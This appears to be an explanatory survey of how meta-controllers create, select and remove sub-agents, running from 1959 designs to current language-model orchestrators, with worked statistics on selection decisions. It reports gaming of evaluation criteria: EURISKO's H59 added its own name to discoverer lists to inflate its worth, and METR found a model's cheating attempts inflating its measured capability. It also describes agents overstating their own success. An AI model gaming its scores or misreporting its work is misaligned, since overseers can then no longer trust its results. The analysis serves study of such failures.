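# Meta-controllers that create and select sub-agents: how they decide, and how their criteria fail

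## What a meta-controller decides and what evidence it has

A meta-controller monitors how the parts of a larger system perform, gives work to some of them, creates new parts and removes old ones. Programmers have built such mechanisms since 1959. The early ones managed small rules inside a single program, while many recent ones manage whole software agents, each built on a language model. The basic difficulty has changed less than the engineering. A meta-controller has to decide which parts should exist, using evidence that arrives late and often comes from the parts themselves.

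In a firm that repairs household heating, a dispatcher assigns technicians to jobs, hires more when there is too much work, and lets some go when there is too little. The dispatcher is the meta-controller. Each technician is a sub-agent, a part of the system that receives a task and chooses its own actions to complete it. "Component" is a broader term for any part whose performance someone evaluates separately. It covers the technicians and also the formula the firm uses to estimate how long a job will take, since the dispatcher can compare the estimates with the hours worked and replace a bad formula. The formula is not a sub-agent, because it doesn't choose actions.

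In software, the dispatcher is often a language model too, and engineers then call it an orchestrator. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a typical case. A lead agent (the orchestrator) plans how to answer a user's question and creates several subagents, which search the web in parallel and return their findings. The lead agent then either prepares the answer or creates more subagents. When the engineers asked for the board members of every information-technology company in the S&P 500, this system found them by splitting up the list, while a single agent that searched step by step failed.

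### Four decisions

A meta-controller needs different evidence for each of its four decisions: which sub-agent gets a task, when to create a sub-agent, what the new one should be, and when to remove one.

The most frequent decision is which component gets a task. A controller that always picks the component with the best record learns nothing more about the others, so many controllers add some randomness. *ORCH* (2026), a paper on merging the answers of several agents, describes a common compromise called ε-greedy selection, in which the controller usually picks the current best agent but tries a random alternative with a small probability ε. Other controllers don't use performance records. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, the orchestrator reads a short description of each subagent and delegates when a task matches. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* therefore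 advises developers to describe when to call a subagent as well as what it specializes in. These descriptions are evidence of what a subagent was built to do, but not of how well it does it.

The choice can be hard even for a carefully designed system. *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (2026) examines routers, programs that send each query to one of several language models. On a well-chosen pair of models, a router that avoided the common faults of commercial products still performed within noise of random assignment.

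Deciding when to create a component is even harder, because no single run shows the same job both with and without it. Zhang (2026) points out in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* that if an orchestrator creates a sub-agent and the run succeeds, the record of that run cannot show whether the orchestrator would have succeeded alone. Averaging over many runs doesn't settle this either, because the runs in which the orchestrator chose to create a sub-agent may have differed from the rest before the sub-agent existed.

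In practice, designers rely on thresholds. *EffGen* (2026), a framework for agents with small language models, computes a complexity score for each query from five weighted factors. It creates sub-agents when the score reaches a fixed value, unless the parent agent is already at the maximum permitted depth. *WorkflowOps* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead checks how well existing agents fit the task. It splits the task into three to seven subtasks, converts each subtask and agent description into a vector of 384 numbers, and scores the fit between them by cosine similarity. If the best score for a subtask falls below a threshold, a language model can write a new agent. Neither threshold compares what a new agent would add with the resources it would use.

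Without explicit limits, an orchestrator may create far more sub-agents than a task needs. Early versions of Anthropic's research system created 50 for simple queries. The engineers then added rules to the prompt that set the number of agents at one for simple fact-finding, two to four for a direct comparison, and more than ten for complex research.

The controller then has to specify what it is creating. In *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026), the orchestrator specifies a subgoal, selected background material, a set of tools and an execution budget. Anthropic's lead agent used to give instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". As a result, one subagent studied the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains. A controller that judged these subagents only by their results would have marked them down for a fault in their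 instructions.

Whether a meta-controller has to decide when to remove a sub-agent depends on how long the sub-agent is meant to last. A sub-agent created for one task needs no separate decision. In *Proactive Agentic Orchestration*, it ends when it submits its result or runs out of time. A permanent sub-agent stays in the pool and takes later tasks, so the meta-controller has to keep checking that it is still useful. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code recommends a reusable custom subagent once a developer keeps creating the same kind of worker with the same instructions. *Long Live the Librarian!* (2026) proposes something in between, a code-search agent that lasts for a whole programming episode, because short-lived agents kept rereading files. In one existing system, up to 27% of the file text that the executor agent read had already been fetched in earlier calls to the same agent.

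Permanent additions also accumulate. The system built by Cheng and colleagues saves each new agent to disk, and its pool can only grow. That may do no harm at the 35 agents it starts with, but Anthropic warns that having too many specialists makes automatic delegation less reliable, so even an idle agent can make the system worse. In this system, at least, finding the right existing agent mattered more than creating new ones. Accuracy fell by 1.7 percentage points when Cheng and colleagues stopped the pool from growing, and by 8.5 points when they replaced the method of matching tasks to agents with a cruder one based on word counts.

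### Six kinds of evidence

To make any of these decisions, a controller needs an evaluation signal, a measurement it uses to judge how well a component performs. Six kinds are common, and they differ in what produces them and how much the component can distort them.

| Signal | Who produces it | How a component can influence it |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward: did the job succeed? | The environment, a test or a customer | By doing the work, or by exploiting a flaw in the test |
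| Prediction error: the gap between forecast and outcome | The component forecasts; the world supplies the outcome | By forecasting only easy cases, or by steering the outcome |
| Price: what others bid or pay | The buyers, often other components | By bidding strategically |
| Running cost: computation, time, money | A meter outside the component | By working efficiently, or by skipping work |
| Self-report: the component's own estimate | The component | Directly |
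| Judge's score | A person or another model | By doing good work, or by pleasing the judge |

Task reward comes closest to what the owner cares about, but it is slow. In *Proactive Agentic Orchestration*, feedback from a sub-agent arrives only when its run ends, often after dozens of steps, and the reward for the whole task arrives only after several such runs. The essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* treats this as a general trade-off. Learning from ground truth such as death or bankruptcy is slow, so systems learn from faster inner signals that may be misguided, and the slow signal constrains the fast ones.

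The reward also applies to the team as a whole. Dividing it among the components that contributed is called the credit assignment problem. Equal division is simple but works badly. Zhang gives the example of a critic agent whose single message, explaining why a plan will not work, turns a 1,500-step run from failure into success. Equal division gives that message the same weight as routine messages, and it gives a full share to a component that contributed almost nothing.

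A meta-controller can judge components by both their predictions and the value of the information they trade. *Meta-Learning Through Learnt Self-Addition*, a thesis from the University of Exeter, describes components that compete for "worth" by making as many accurate predictions as they can. They can also trade information to other components for a share of the worth those components receive. The system periodically removes components with low worth and uses worth to guide the creation of new ones. Because worth depends on the number of predictions as well as their accuracy, a component gains little by predicting only a few obvious cases.

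Running cost is the easiest signal to measure, but counting tokens (the word fragments that language models process) doesn't capture all the overhead of adding agents. Anthropic's multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many tokens as a chat does. *The Orchestrator's Tax*, an essay by a programmer running four subagents on one piece of code, points out that every additional agent also repeats some work and gives the orchestrator another stream of results to reconcile.

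Agents' self-reports are easy to get, but they can be badly wrong even when the agent is not being dishonest. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents to estimate their chance of success before, during and after a task. Some agents that succeeded 22% of the time predicted 77%. Estimates made before the task tended to separate successes from failures better than reviews made afterwards, even though the agent had more information by then. The difference was not always significant.

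A separate judge can replace a component's estimate of its own work, but the judge also makes errors. Anthropic had a language model grade research reports on criteria such as factual accuracy and completeness, but human testers noticed that early agents preferred content farms to academic papers. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) tested a supervising agent that read other agents' analyses and estimated how often a repeat would give a more positive answer. Its estimates correlated only moderately with the actual results (0.34) when the data contained a real effect, and less (0.18) when the data contained none, which is when an owner most needs the warning.

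### One decision in numbers

Suppose a success is worth 10 in the owner's chosen unit. The current component succeeds on 60% of tasks, and the controller expects a new one to succeed on 70%. The new one would cost 150 to create and an extra 0.5 per task to run. *AOrchestra* (2026), whose orchestrator designs each sub-agent when it is needed, aims to maximize success minus a weighted cost, and the same subtraction works here. Each task sent to the new component brings in an extra 0.10 × 10 = 1 on average.

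With 200 tasks left, the gain is 200 and the cost is 150 + 200 × 0.5 = 250, so the controller should not create the component. With 400 left, the gain is 400 and the cost 350, so it should. In general, creation pays when

N × (v × d − c) > K,

where N is the number of tasks left, v the value of a success, d the improvement in the success rate, c the extra running cost per task and K the cost of creation. Here the two sides balance at N = 300.

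Deciding whether to remove a component takes a different calculation, because the 150 used to create it can't be recovered. The component is worth keeping if it beats the old one by more than 5 points, enough to cover the 0.5 per task, even if creating it was a mistake.

All this assumes that the 60% and 70% are accurate. The standard error of a success rate p over n trials, roughly the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one, is √(p(1 − p)/n). If the 60% comes from 30 trials, its standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4/30) ≈ 0.09, or about 9 points, which is nearly as large as the 10-point advantage the decision depends on. The usual 95% interval runs from about 42% to 78%, so the present component's true success rate could easily be 70% already.

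The new component has not been tried, so its 70% rate is a forecast. If the controller did run it 30 times, the difference between the two measured rates would have a standard error of about 12 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true 10-point difference at the conventional 5% significance level, the controller would need around 350 trials of each component, which is more than the 300 tasks the new one needs to break even. A small error in the forecast could also make the new component a net loss. With 400 tasks left, an advantage of 8 points instead of 10 means a gain of 320 against a cost of 350. If a controller tests many candidates and keeps the top scorer, luck also helps decide which one it keeps.

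Large differences can be detected with few tests. Anthropic reports that early in development a prompt change might raise the success rate from 30% to 80%, and that about 20 test queries were often enough to see changes clearly. With 20 queries, a 50-point gap is more than three times its standard error. A controller whose sub-agents already work fairly well will probably see 10-point gaps more often than 50-point ones.

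### When the criterion itself goes wrong

A selection criterion is the rule that turns evaluation signals into decisions to use, create, copy or remove components. More trials reduce noise in the signals, but they cannot fix a bad criterion. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, and this can happen in several ways.

Gaming a criterion means scoring well on it, intentionally or not, without providing what its designer wanted it to measure. For example, a technician who refuses jobs on difficult boilers games a success rate. Gaming can severely distort a measurement. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, estimated the length of task that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completes half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted attempts at cheating as failures, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR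 considers neither figure robust.

Drift is a gradual change in what a criterion rewards, caused by changes in the tasks, the components or the evaluator. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026), a survey of routers, identifies two common causes: users send queries unlike those in the training data, and the pool of models behind the router changes. Zhang warns that an evaluator from the same model family as the agents it grades may drift along with them until its score carries no information.

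Collapse occurs when nearly all work goes to one or a few components and the rest stop contributing. *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026) describes a router whose training rewarded only accuracy. One choice was correct for 79.3% of the queries, and the router learned to make that choice every time. *Raw-Routed Mixture of Adapters* (2026) shows that collapse can also reinforce itself in neural networks where a router and several specialist modules share an earlier layer. If the layer and the router train together, the layer adjusts to favour whichever module already gets the most work, and the router then sends that module even more.

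## 1959–1983: Pandemonium and EURISKO, programs that created and scored their own parts

*Pandemonium* (Selfridge, 1959) describes one of the first designs for a program that replaces its own parts, a machine for recognising patterns such as letters. The machine has four levels of small programs, which Selfridge called demons. Data demons at the bottom hold the image. Above them, each subdemon computes one feature, such as whether the image contains a horizontal bar. Each letter has a cognitive demon, which multiplies the features by its own weights and adds up the results. Selfridge called this sum a shriek, and a decision demon at the top picks the letter with the largest one.

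The subdemons are components, not sub-agents. In a simpler version of the design, every cognitive demon did all its own computing. Selfridge moved the common computations into subdemons because many letters share features. He also argued that a set of nearly independent modules is easier to modify than a machine whose parts all interact at once.

The designer picks the first subdemons and guesses their weights, and the machine improves the weights with practice. It then gives each subdemon a worth based on its use to the decision, removes those with low worth, and makes new ones by altering good subdemons or combining them. The simplest measure of this kind adds up the sizes of the weights:

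W(i) = |w(i,1)| + |w(i,2)| + … + |w(i,m)|,

where w(i,j) is the weight that cognitive demon j gives to subdemon i, and m is the number of cognitive demons. A subdemon with small weights everywhere hardly affects any decision, so removing it looks safe.

A measure like this can miss a detector that is useful only alongside another. Suppose one letter always shows both of two features or neither, while a second letter always shows exactly one. If each feature appears in half the examples of each letter, neither feature's detector helps on its own. The best-fitting weights are zero, so both detectors have zero worth. Combining them into a new detector that checks whether the features are both present or both absent would separate the letters perfectly, but a controller that combines only high-worth detectors will never try that pair.

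Duplicate detectors cause a different error. If two detectors compute the same feature, they may split its weight, so each looks half as useful as it would alone, and a controller that removes both at once loses the feature. The controller could avoid this by switching off one detector at a time and measuring how much performance drops. But such tests often give little information. Minsky observed in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961) that in difficult problems, a small change to a parameter usually makes either no difference to performance or a large one. He also listed the two important problems in pattern recognition as inventing useful new properties and combining them.

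### How EURISKO scored its parts

Pandemonium's rules for removing and creating detectors stay fixed. Douglas Lenat of Stanford University spent six years on EURISKO, a program in which such rules were components too. Lenat explains in *EURISKO* (1983) that his earlier program, AM, had explored elementary mathematics with a fixed set of heuristics, or rules of thumb. AM eventually stalled because it couldn't find new heuristics for the new fields it uncovered. EURISKO was an attempt to discover heuristics as well as concepts.

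EURISKO stores everything as a "unit", a record with named slots. Numbers, wargame weapons, heuristics and even kinds of slot each have one. Units can carry two scores from 0 to 1000. For a weapon, Worth measures how useful the weapon is in battle, while MyWorth measures how useful its record has been to the program. Lenat's example is the energy gun, which started at 500 on both. Many simulated battles showed that enough armour made a ship invulnerable to energy guns, and the gun's Worth fell to 100. The program had also spent time comparing the gun with other weapons and learned little, so the gun's MyWorth fell too, but only to 400. Lenat says MyWorth reflects several factors, including wasted computing time and the share of modifications that proved fruitful, but he gives no formula.

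A falling score shows that a component is doing badly, but not why. EURISKO used the energy gun's losses to derive the heuristic that a weapon which can't hit at all at one range is probably not worth having in large numbers. Lenat thought the heuristic was good, but the gun's main problem was armour rather than range.

The program runs three nested loops. Each selects something, executes it and then reviews the result in what Lenat calls a "post-mortem". The outer loop picks a topic, such as games or number theory, and stays with it for minutes to days. The middle loop picks a task from that topic's agenda, and the inner loop picks a heuristic to apply to the task. Before starting a task, the program re-evaluates the reasons for doing it. Reasons go stale but new ones rarely turn up at this stage, so a task's rating usually stays the same or falls. If the top task drops below the second,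 the program puts it back and checks the new top task, without having to recheck the whole list.

The review of a task covers how long it took, how much memory it used and how many heuristics succeeded. A task that failed usually goes back on the agenda, together with new tasks that might make it succeed next time. The review of a single heuristic only records details such as the time and space it used and the units it created.

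### When to split an agenda or a slot

EURISKO had explicit rules for creating new topics. If an agenda held more than four times as many tasks as the average agenda, the program tried to split it into about three. If an agenda's tasks required consulting units at more than ten times the rate for other agendas, it tried to split the agenda into two. The new topics could follow known subdivisions of the old one; otherwise, the program looked for groups of concepts that came up often in this agenda's tasks and rarely elsewhere.

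Under the four-times rule, one of n agendas exceeds four times the average only when it holds more than 4/n of all entries, so the rule could never apply with four or fewer agendas. EURISKO started with eight topics, so the first split under this rule required one agenda to hold more than half of all entries. Each split makes the next one easier because it adds an agenda and lowers the required share. With 16 agendas, anything more than a quarter would be enough.

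Another rule merged agendas that had become too small back into more general ones. In one run EURISKO split the Games agenda into one for the wargame Traveller and one for all other games. The Traveller agenda shrank as the program ran out of things to try, and some days later EURISKO merged it back. Lenat thought the general agenda should also take over a little of the small one's values and heuristics, but in practice only the tasks moved.

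These rules measure workload and, like the complexity thresholds in recent agent frameworks, don't compare results with and without the new component. But a mistaken split did fairly little harm, because the merging rule let the program undo it.

A similar rule created new kinds of slot. When a slot averaged three times as many entries per unit as was normal for all slots, EURISKO looked for ways to divide it. The Parts slot had held few entries until Lenat applied the program to three-dimensional chip design, where devices had dozens of parts and sometimes hundreds. EURISKO replaced it with slots such as Gates and DopedRegions. On average, it defined one new kind of slot for every seven heuristics it found.

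### Heuristics that made heuristics

Since a heuristic was a unit like any other, the program could apply heuristics to heuristics. For years the results were terrible. Each heuristic had one large block of code for its conditions and another for its actions, and changing a block almost always broke it. Lenat gradually divided the blocks among dozens of specialised slots. As the average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3, the same operations began to produce a high percentage of valid heuristics. Better scoring could not have achieved this, because the program could only select among the variants it generated.

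Evaluating a rule that makes other rules also takes a lot of work. Lenat estimates that testing a heuristic takes about ten times as much effort as testing an ordinary concept, because it may require creating and testing a dozen concepts.

EURISKO's checks worked in the case of heuristic H12. Each heuristic had a quick test of whether it might be relevant to a task and a more careful test of whether it was. EURISKO had used H12 many times, and another heuristic was to generalise any operator that had often succeeded. EURISKO therefore made a copy, H12′, which joined the parts of the quick test with OR instead of AND. H12′ passed the quick test much more often than H12, but it passed the careful test no more often. EURISKO detected this and eliminated the copy. If it had scored heuristics by how often they seemed relevant, H12′ would have looked like an improvement.

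EURISKO then wrote several heuristics that would have prevented the mistake. One forbade replacing AND with OR in the conditions of a heuristic, another forbade generalising the quick test at all, and a third forbade changing the main connective in any slot. Most of them were probably too sweeping, so the program gave each only some chance of being followed and recorded its results. The first survived, as did a variant of the second. *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* (Lenat, 1983) describes making new heuristics as compiling the learner's hindsight.

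In wargames EURISKO could test an explanation by running the alternative, which most meta-controllers can't do. After a simulated battle between two fleets, it listed their differences and generated several rules, each of which would have favoured the winner. It checked these rules against recorded battles. If more than one survived, it designed new fleets that each followed one rule and broke the others, and made them fight. When the results were circular, with fleet A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, it kept all the rules involved but lowered their worth, then tried a very different design.

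EURISKO did much worse when it measured only part of what mattered. One general heuristic recommended replacing a function with a faster one wherever the faster one could often do the same job. In Lisp, the language EURISKO was written in, EQUAL checks whether two items have the same content, while the faster EQ checks whether they are the same object in memory, so two separate lists with the same content are EQUAL but not EQ. EURISKO replaced EQUAL with EQ in parts of its own code, which occasionally helped but usually introduced bugs. The heuristic took account of the time saved but not of how often the answer would be wrong. Later experiments with Lisp's basic data destroyed the environment the program was running in. After trying EQ and a similar shortcut, EURISKO defined a class of functions that were fast but dangerous.

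### H59 and the protected code

H59 was one of the first heuristics that EURISKO created, and its Worth quickly reached 999. Lenat and his colleagues were excited, but at first they could not see what it was doing so well. Whenever the program made a new conjecture with a high worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. EURISKO credited the heuristics on that list, so H59's Worth rose even though it had discovered nothing.

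This required no intention, because the program generated many variants and kept those that scored well, and a rule that edited the credit records scored very well. H59 could also claim credit without giving anything up, whereas rules in later systems had to bid for influence.

Lenat found this kind of manipulation particularly hard to prevent. The heuristics had full access to EURISKO's code, so they could also have changed any safeguard he added. If he had written a check that removed false names from the list of discoverers, for example, a heuristic that happened to disable it would have gained credit, and selection would then have favoured heuristics that did so.

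Lenat finally set aside a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the system could not modify, which gave EURISKO a part of its evaluation that its heuristics couldn't rewrite. This probably sacrificed little flexibility, since Lenat reports that whenever the program tried to modify its own control code, it introduced bugs. Designers of self-modifying agents in 2025 and 2026 again have to decide which parts the agents can't modify.

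But protecting code doesn't correct a faulty criterion. H59 earned credit by adding a name to a record that the scoring procedure used, without changing the procedure itself. If ordinary heuristics could still write to that record, protecting the procedure would not have stopped H59. The protected code would have had to fill in the record itself, by tracking which heuristic was running when a conjecture appeared. Even then, a heuristic could earn credit by producing conjectures that the program overvalued. Lenat doesn't list what the meta-level contained or give figures on how often such cases arose before or after he added it.

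A stranger failure came from an experiment that Lenat calls "daring but ill-advised". EURISKO created a heuristic to eliminate all machine-made heuristics, on the grounds that they were terrible. This heuristic was itself machine-made, and EURISKO happened to remove it among the first, which ended the purge. With a different order of removal, EURISKO could have lost much of what it had learned, including 11 heuristics that Lenat considered valuable, produced in about 500 hours of work on mathematics. Heuristics were selected for removal by their origin, regardless of how well they had performed. Protecting the scoring code might not have prevented this, because removing heuristics was part of the program's normal work.

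### How much of the success was EURISKO's

EURISKO is best known for winning a national tournament of Traveller's fleet-design game in 1981 and again in 1982 under changed rules. Each player spent a trillion imaginary credits on warships. Most opponents in 1981 brought about 20 large ships with huge guns. EURISKO's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small missiles.

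Many of EURISKO's best ideas exploited gaps in the rulebook. Under those rules, a hit on the crew reduced its number to the next lower power of ten. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, still enough to run the ship. Such designs would have offered very little guidance for real fleets, but Lenat didn't regard this as a failure, because he wanted to win the tournament and the simulated battles measured a fleet's ability to do so.

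Lenat's involvement makes it hard to tell how much of this the program did by itself. He had added 146 units about the game by hand. Each morning, after roughly 12 hours of machine time, he also went through the results, removed heuristics he considered invalid or undesirable, and rewarded those he understood and liked. His judgment was therefore part of the selection criterion for the most famous results. He credited about 60% of the win to himself and 40% to EURISKO, and said that neither could have won alone. A LessWrong article adds that having to enter new concepts and starting heuristics for every subject greatly limited the program.

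EURISKO's results in other fields were mixed. In chip design, about one in 500 plausible candidates was an interesting device, and one of these became the basic building block of the group's later designs. In mathematics, EURISKO considered about a thousand new concepts and judged 200 of them interesting. People who inspected them later agreed, but the program found no powerful new heuristics specific to set theory or number theory. Lenat also concluded that AM's success looked much more like a fluke once he saw how closely short Lisp expressions happen to match useful mathematical ideas.

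A commenter on the forum Hacker News writes that members of the Traveller community dispute Lenat's account and that nobody has replicated the result. The commenter names no witnesses, and Lenat's paper cites a 1981 report of the tournament in a Traveller journal, so the comment is weak evidence against the wins themselves. The complaint about replication is stronger, because Lenat kept EURISKO's source code private and outsiders had to rely on his papers for four decades.

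That changed in November 2023, a few months after Lenat's death. In White_Flame's *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, a programmer describes how a search for old file names led to Lenat's files in a public archive of Stanford's computers. The files, which a password had protected during his lifetime, included AM, EURISKO and material on Traveller. Another programmer then ran EURISKO almost unchanged on Medley Interlisp, a revived version of the Lisp system it was written for. The code repository *EURISKO*, by seveno4, gives instructions for doing the same.

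The recovered code makes it hard to claim that no working program existed. It doesn't confirm the tournament story or the rise of H59, and the Stanford files may differ from the version that competed, because Lenat ran the fleet designs on Xerox machines. The code alone also can't show what he deleted or rewarded each morning. A better test would start from the fleet Lenat originally supplied and run the program for roughly the original 1,300 hours, with nobody removing bad heuristics.

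## 1985–2001: Rules that bid for control and multiply when they earn

In the classifier systems of John Holland, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, a rule gives up some of its credit each time it acts, whereas EURISKO's H59 gained credit without giving anything up. Holland and his colleagues wanted their systems to learn without the "brittleness" of most expert systems, according to a passage Bull and Kovacs quote in *Foundations of Learning Classifier Systems*. That required a way to create new rules as well as test existing ones.

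A classifier is a rule with a condition and an action, both written as short strings. The condition 1#0, for example, matches the messages 110 and 100, because # stands for either 0 or 1. When a rule acts, it posts a message, which may trigger other rules or make a robot move. Each rule also has a strength, a number that records how useful the rule has been and that it draws on to bid.

### How a reward travels back along a chain

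Holland (1985) treats each rule as a "middleman" in an economy. Rules that match the current messages compete by bidding. Rule C bids

B(C, t) = c × r(C) × S(C, t),

where S is the rule's strength at time t, c is a small constant such as 1/8, and r is its specificity, which is higher when the condition has fewer wildcards. If C wins, it pays its bid:

S(C, t+1) = S(C, t) − B(C, t).

The payment goes to C's suppliers, the rules whose messages satisfied its condition. In the simplest version they share it equally. C can then recover the payment from whichever rule its own message triggers, or from a reward. Holland called this method the bucket brigade, after a line of people passing buckets of water.

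Suppose rules A, B and C always act in that order, and the environment gives C a reward of 50. Each rule starts with a strength of 100 and bids a tenth of it. In the first run, A loses 10, which no rule receives because the environment triggered A. B gives 10 to A, and C gives 10 to B. C then receives the 50.

| Runs completed | Strength of A | Strength of B | Strength of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
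| 1 | 100 | 100 | 140 |
| 2 | 100 | 104 | 176 |
| 3 | 100.4 | 111.2 | 208.4 |
| 10 | 128 | 206 | 361 |
| 50 | 455 | 486 | 498 |

Only C gains from the first run. In the second, C bids 14, so B gains 4. A gains nothing until the third. All three strengths approach 500, where every rule pays 50 and receives 50. A therefore eventually gets credit for a reward it never received directly, and no part of the program has to store the whole chain. But credit moves back only one rule per run, so long chains take many runs to learn.

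The system creates rules with a genetic algorithm, a search method that copies successful candidates with random changes and recombines their parts. According to the patent *Adaptive computing system*, the new rules are based on the strongest existing ones and replace the weakest. Strength therefore determines both which rules act now and which kinds exist later.

Another patent, *Method of controlling a classifier system*, describes a more targeted way to create rules. When the program finds two rules that act one after the other, and the second receives a substantial payment, it can create two new rules meant to carry rewards back to the early part of the chain faster.

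Holland's bidding formula gives specific rules an advantage, which would let an exception override a general default, but the advantage fades as strengths settle because a specific rule also pays more when it wins. A rule's strength stops changing when its payments equal its income, so its bid ends up equal to its average income, whatever its specificity.

In *Bid Competition and Specificity Reconsidered*, Stewart Wilson of the Rowland Institute for Science reached a similar conclusion by experiment. He found that specificity should not affect the amount a rule pays. In general, bidding didn't improve performance either, though he warned that his simplified system might not behave like the standard one.

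### The strong overgeneral rule

An overgeneral rule applies in situations that call for different actions. It is a *strong* overgeneral rule if it also outbids rules that act correctly. *Towards a Theory of Strong Overgeneral Classifiers* calls such rules the Achilles' heel of traditional classifier systems.

Suppose a system visits two states equally often, and a general rule takes the same action in both. The action earns 1000 in state 1 but nothing in state 2, where a specialist that acts only in that state would earn 200. The general rule's bid settles near its average earnings of 500, while the specialist can't sustain a bid above 200. The general rule therefore outbids the specialist in state 2, and the system earns 1000 per pair of visits instead of the possible 1200.

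Letting the specialist win for a while would not help, because the general rule would then act only in state 1, and its average would rise towards 1000. Visiting state 2 more often would not help either. If 90% of visits were to state 2, the general rule would average 100 and lose to the specialist there. But it would then earn 1000 every time it acted. Once its bid passed 200, it would take over state 2 again, and the two rules would keep alternating.

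Another specialist, for state 1, could break the deadlock. It would earn 1000 there and could outbid the general rule, leaving that rule only the state where it earns nothing. But the genetic algorithm would first have to create this specialist with enough strength to win its early auctions.

Meanwhile the genetic algorithm favours the wrong rule. At a steady bid, strength equals average income divided by c × r, so a general rule half as specific as the specialist would have five times its strength. The bucket brigade has measured both incomes correctly, but the criterion is wrong because it compares averages from different sets of situations, while the system has to choose the better action in this one.

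If the reward for the right action were 1000 in both states, the state-2 specialist would easily beat the general rule. Kovacs and his co-authors show that strong overgeneral rules depend on the reward function, and suggest what kinds of reward would avoid them. But in tasks with several steps, the designer doesn't fully control what each action is worth. A correct move just before a large reward may be worth much more than an equally correct one many steps earlier. Kovacs shows in *Strength or Accuracy?* that all non-trivial multi-step tasks have this unevenness, even if the designer didn't intend to favour one state.

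### XCS: breeding rules for accurate predictions

*Classifier Fitness Based on Accuracy* (Wilson, 1995) introduced XCS, a classifier system in which each rule predicts the payment that will follow its action. The genetic algorithm favours rules whose predictions are accurate, rather than rules that receive high payment. This was partly a return to an earlier idea. According to an introduction to a volume on classifier systems, Holland's first implementation, from 1978, also based fitness largely on how accurately a rule predicted reward.

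In the two-state example, the general rule predicts 500 and is wrong by 500 every time. The specialist predicts 200 and is exactly right, so XCS breeds from it even though it receives less reward. XCS still uses predicted reward to choose among the actions available in the current state, but no longer to decide which rules survive.

XCS runs the genetic algorithm within niches, which are groups of rules that match the same situation, so a rule for easy cases doesn't compete with one for hard cases. XCS also tends to produce rules that are as general as they can be while remaining accurate.

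When no rule matches a situation, XCS creates one that does, usually with some wildcards in its condition. This step, called covering, needs no estimate of what the new rule will add, because the system otherwise has no rule to follow. But in its simplest form, covering happens only when no rule matches, so one bad rule that matches every situation would prevent it.

Kovacs reports in *Rule Fitness and Pathology in Learning Classifier Systems* that XCS appears to adapt and generalise well in some simple tasks where strength-based systems do poorly. He attributes the difference to strong overgeneral rules and to "fit" overgeneral rules, which have an advantage in reproduction rather than in choosing actions. His analysis uses extremely simplified classifier systems, so it explains the kind of error better than its frequency.

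The new criterion also created problems. A rule that always recommends the wrong action in state 2 and predicts a payoff of 0 is perfectly accurate, so XCS keeps it. Wilson describes the result as a complete map from situations and actions to payoffs. Even the two-state example, with two actions in each state, has four state-action pairs to map, while good behaviour needs only two rules. The system can use the extra rules to avoid bad actions, but they take up space and evaluation time.

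A rule's fitness in XCS also depends on which rules it is compared with, because XCS scores accuracy relative to the other rules in the same niche. If a niche contains only two poor rules, with accuracies of 0.02 and 0.01, they get two-thirds and one-third of the total, the same shares as rules with accuracies of 0.8 and 0.4. The better of two bad rules can therefore have a high fitness score and reproduce as if it predicted well.

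Random rewards cause a different kind of error. If the right action earns a reward of 1000 half the time and nothing otherwise, for reasons the system can't observe, even the best prediction is off by 500 each time. This error is as large as the overgeneral rule's, but a controller can't reduce it by splitting the rule into more specialized ones.

Bull (2014), in *Exploiting generalisation symmetries in accuracy-based learning classifier systems*, points out that niches may also hinder generalisations that are the same, or nearly the same, for different actions. He gave each rule several actions, with separate accuracy and reward records for each action, and found that this improved performance on problems with such symmetries.

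High scores also don't prove that the system is good at creating rules. Kovacs and Kerber, in *High Classification Accuracy Does Not Imply Effective Genetic Search*, restricted a system to its initial random rules and still got high accuracy on small logical functions, which are a common test. These functions need few rules, and a large enough random collection already contains useful ones. To show that rule creation produced a high score, researchers therefore have to compare it with the score from a run without rule creation.

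### Who owns the right to act?

Eric Baum of the NEC Research Institute kept Holland's payments but changed which rules could receive them. Baum and Durdanovic (2000), in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*, argue that classifier systems fail to form long chains because rules can earn money while harming the system. Many rules are active at once and usually share the reward, so a rule can profit just by being active when the reward arrives.

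Suppose four rules together earn a reward of 100 and split it equally, so each gets 25. A fifth rule joins with an action that lowers the reward to 80, and each now gets 16. The fifth rule profits as long as it bids less than 16, even though the system earns 20 less than before. H59 had profited from other heuristics' work in much the same way.

Kwee, Hutter and Schmidhuber, in *Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds*, describe how Holland's system replaced bankrupt rules with new ones that had newly created money, which could cause inflation. Schmidhuber's 1987 PSALM designs conserved money but didn't strictly protect ownership, so one agent could steal money from another and spend it on something useless.

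Baum's Hayek machine is named after the economist Friedrich Hayek. It consists of small programs that Baum calls agents because they sense the world, compute and act. The central claim of *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots* (Baum, 1996) is that a new agent can enter the market if and only if its expected usefulness exceeds that of its direct competitors.

Hayek3, the version that Baum and Durdanovic tested in 2000, auctions the whole world to one agent at a time. Each agent simulates its program on the current state and estimates the value of the state it would reach. It bids that estimate, or all its wealth if it has less. The winner pays the previous owner, acts, collects any reward and receives the next winner's bid. Because the bid depends on the state, an agent can bid high in one situation and nothing in another, which a rule with a single strength can't do.

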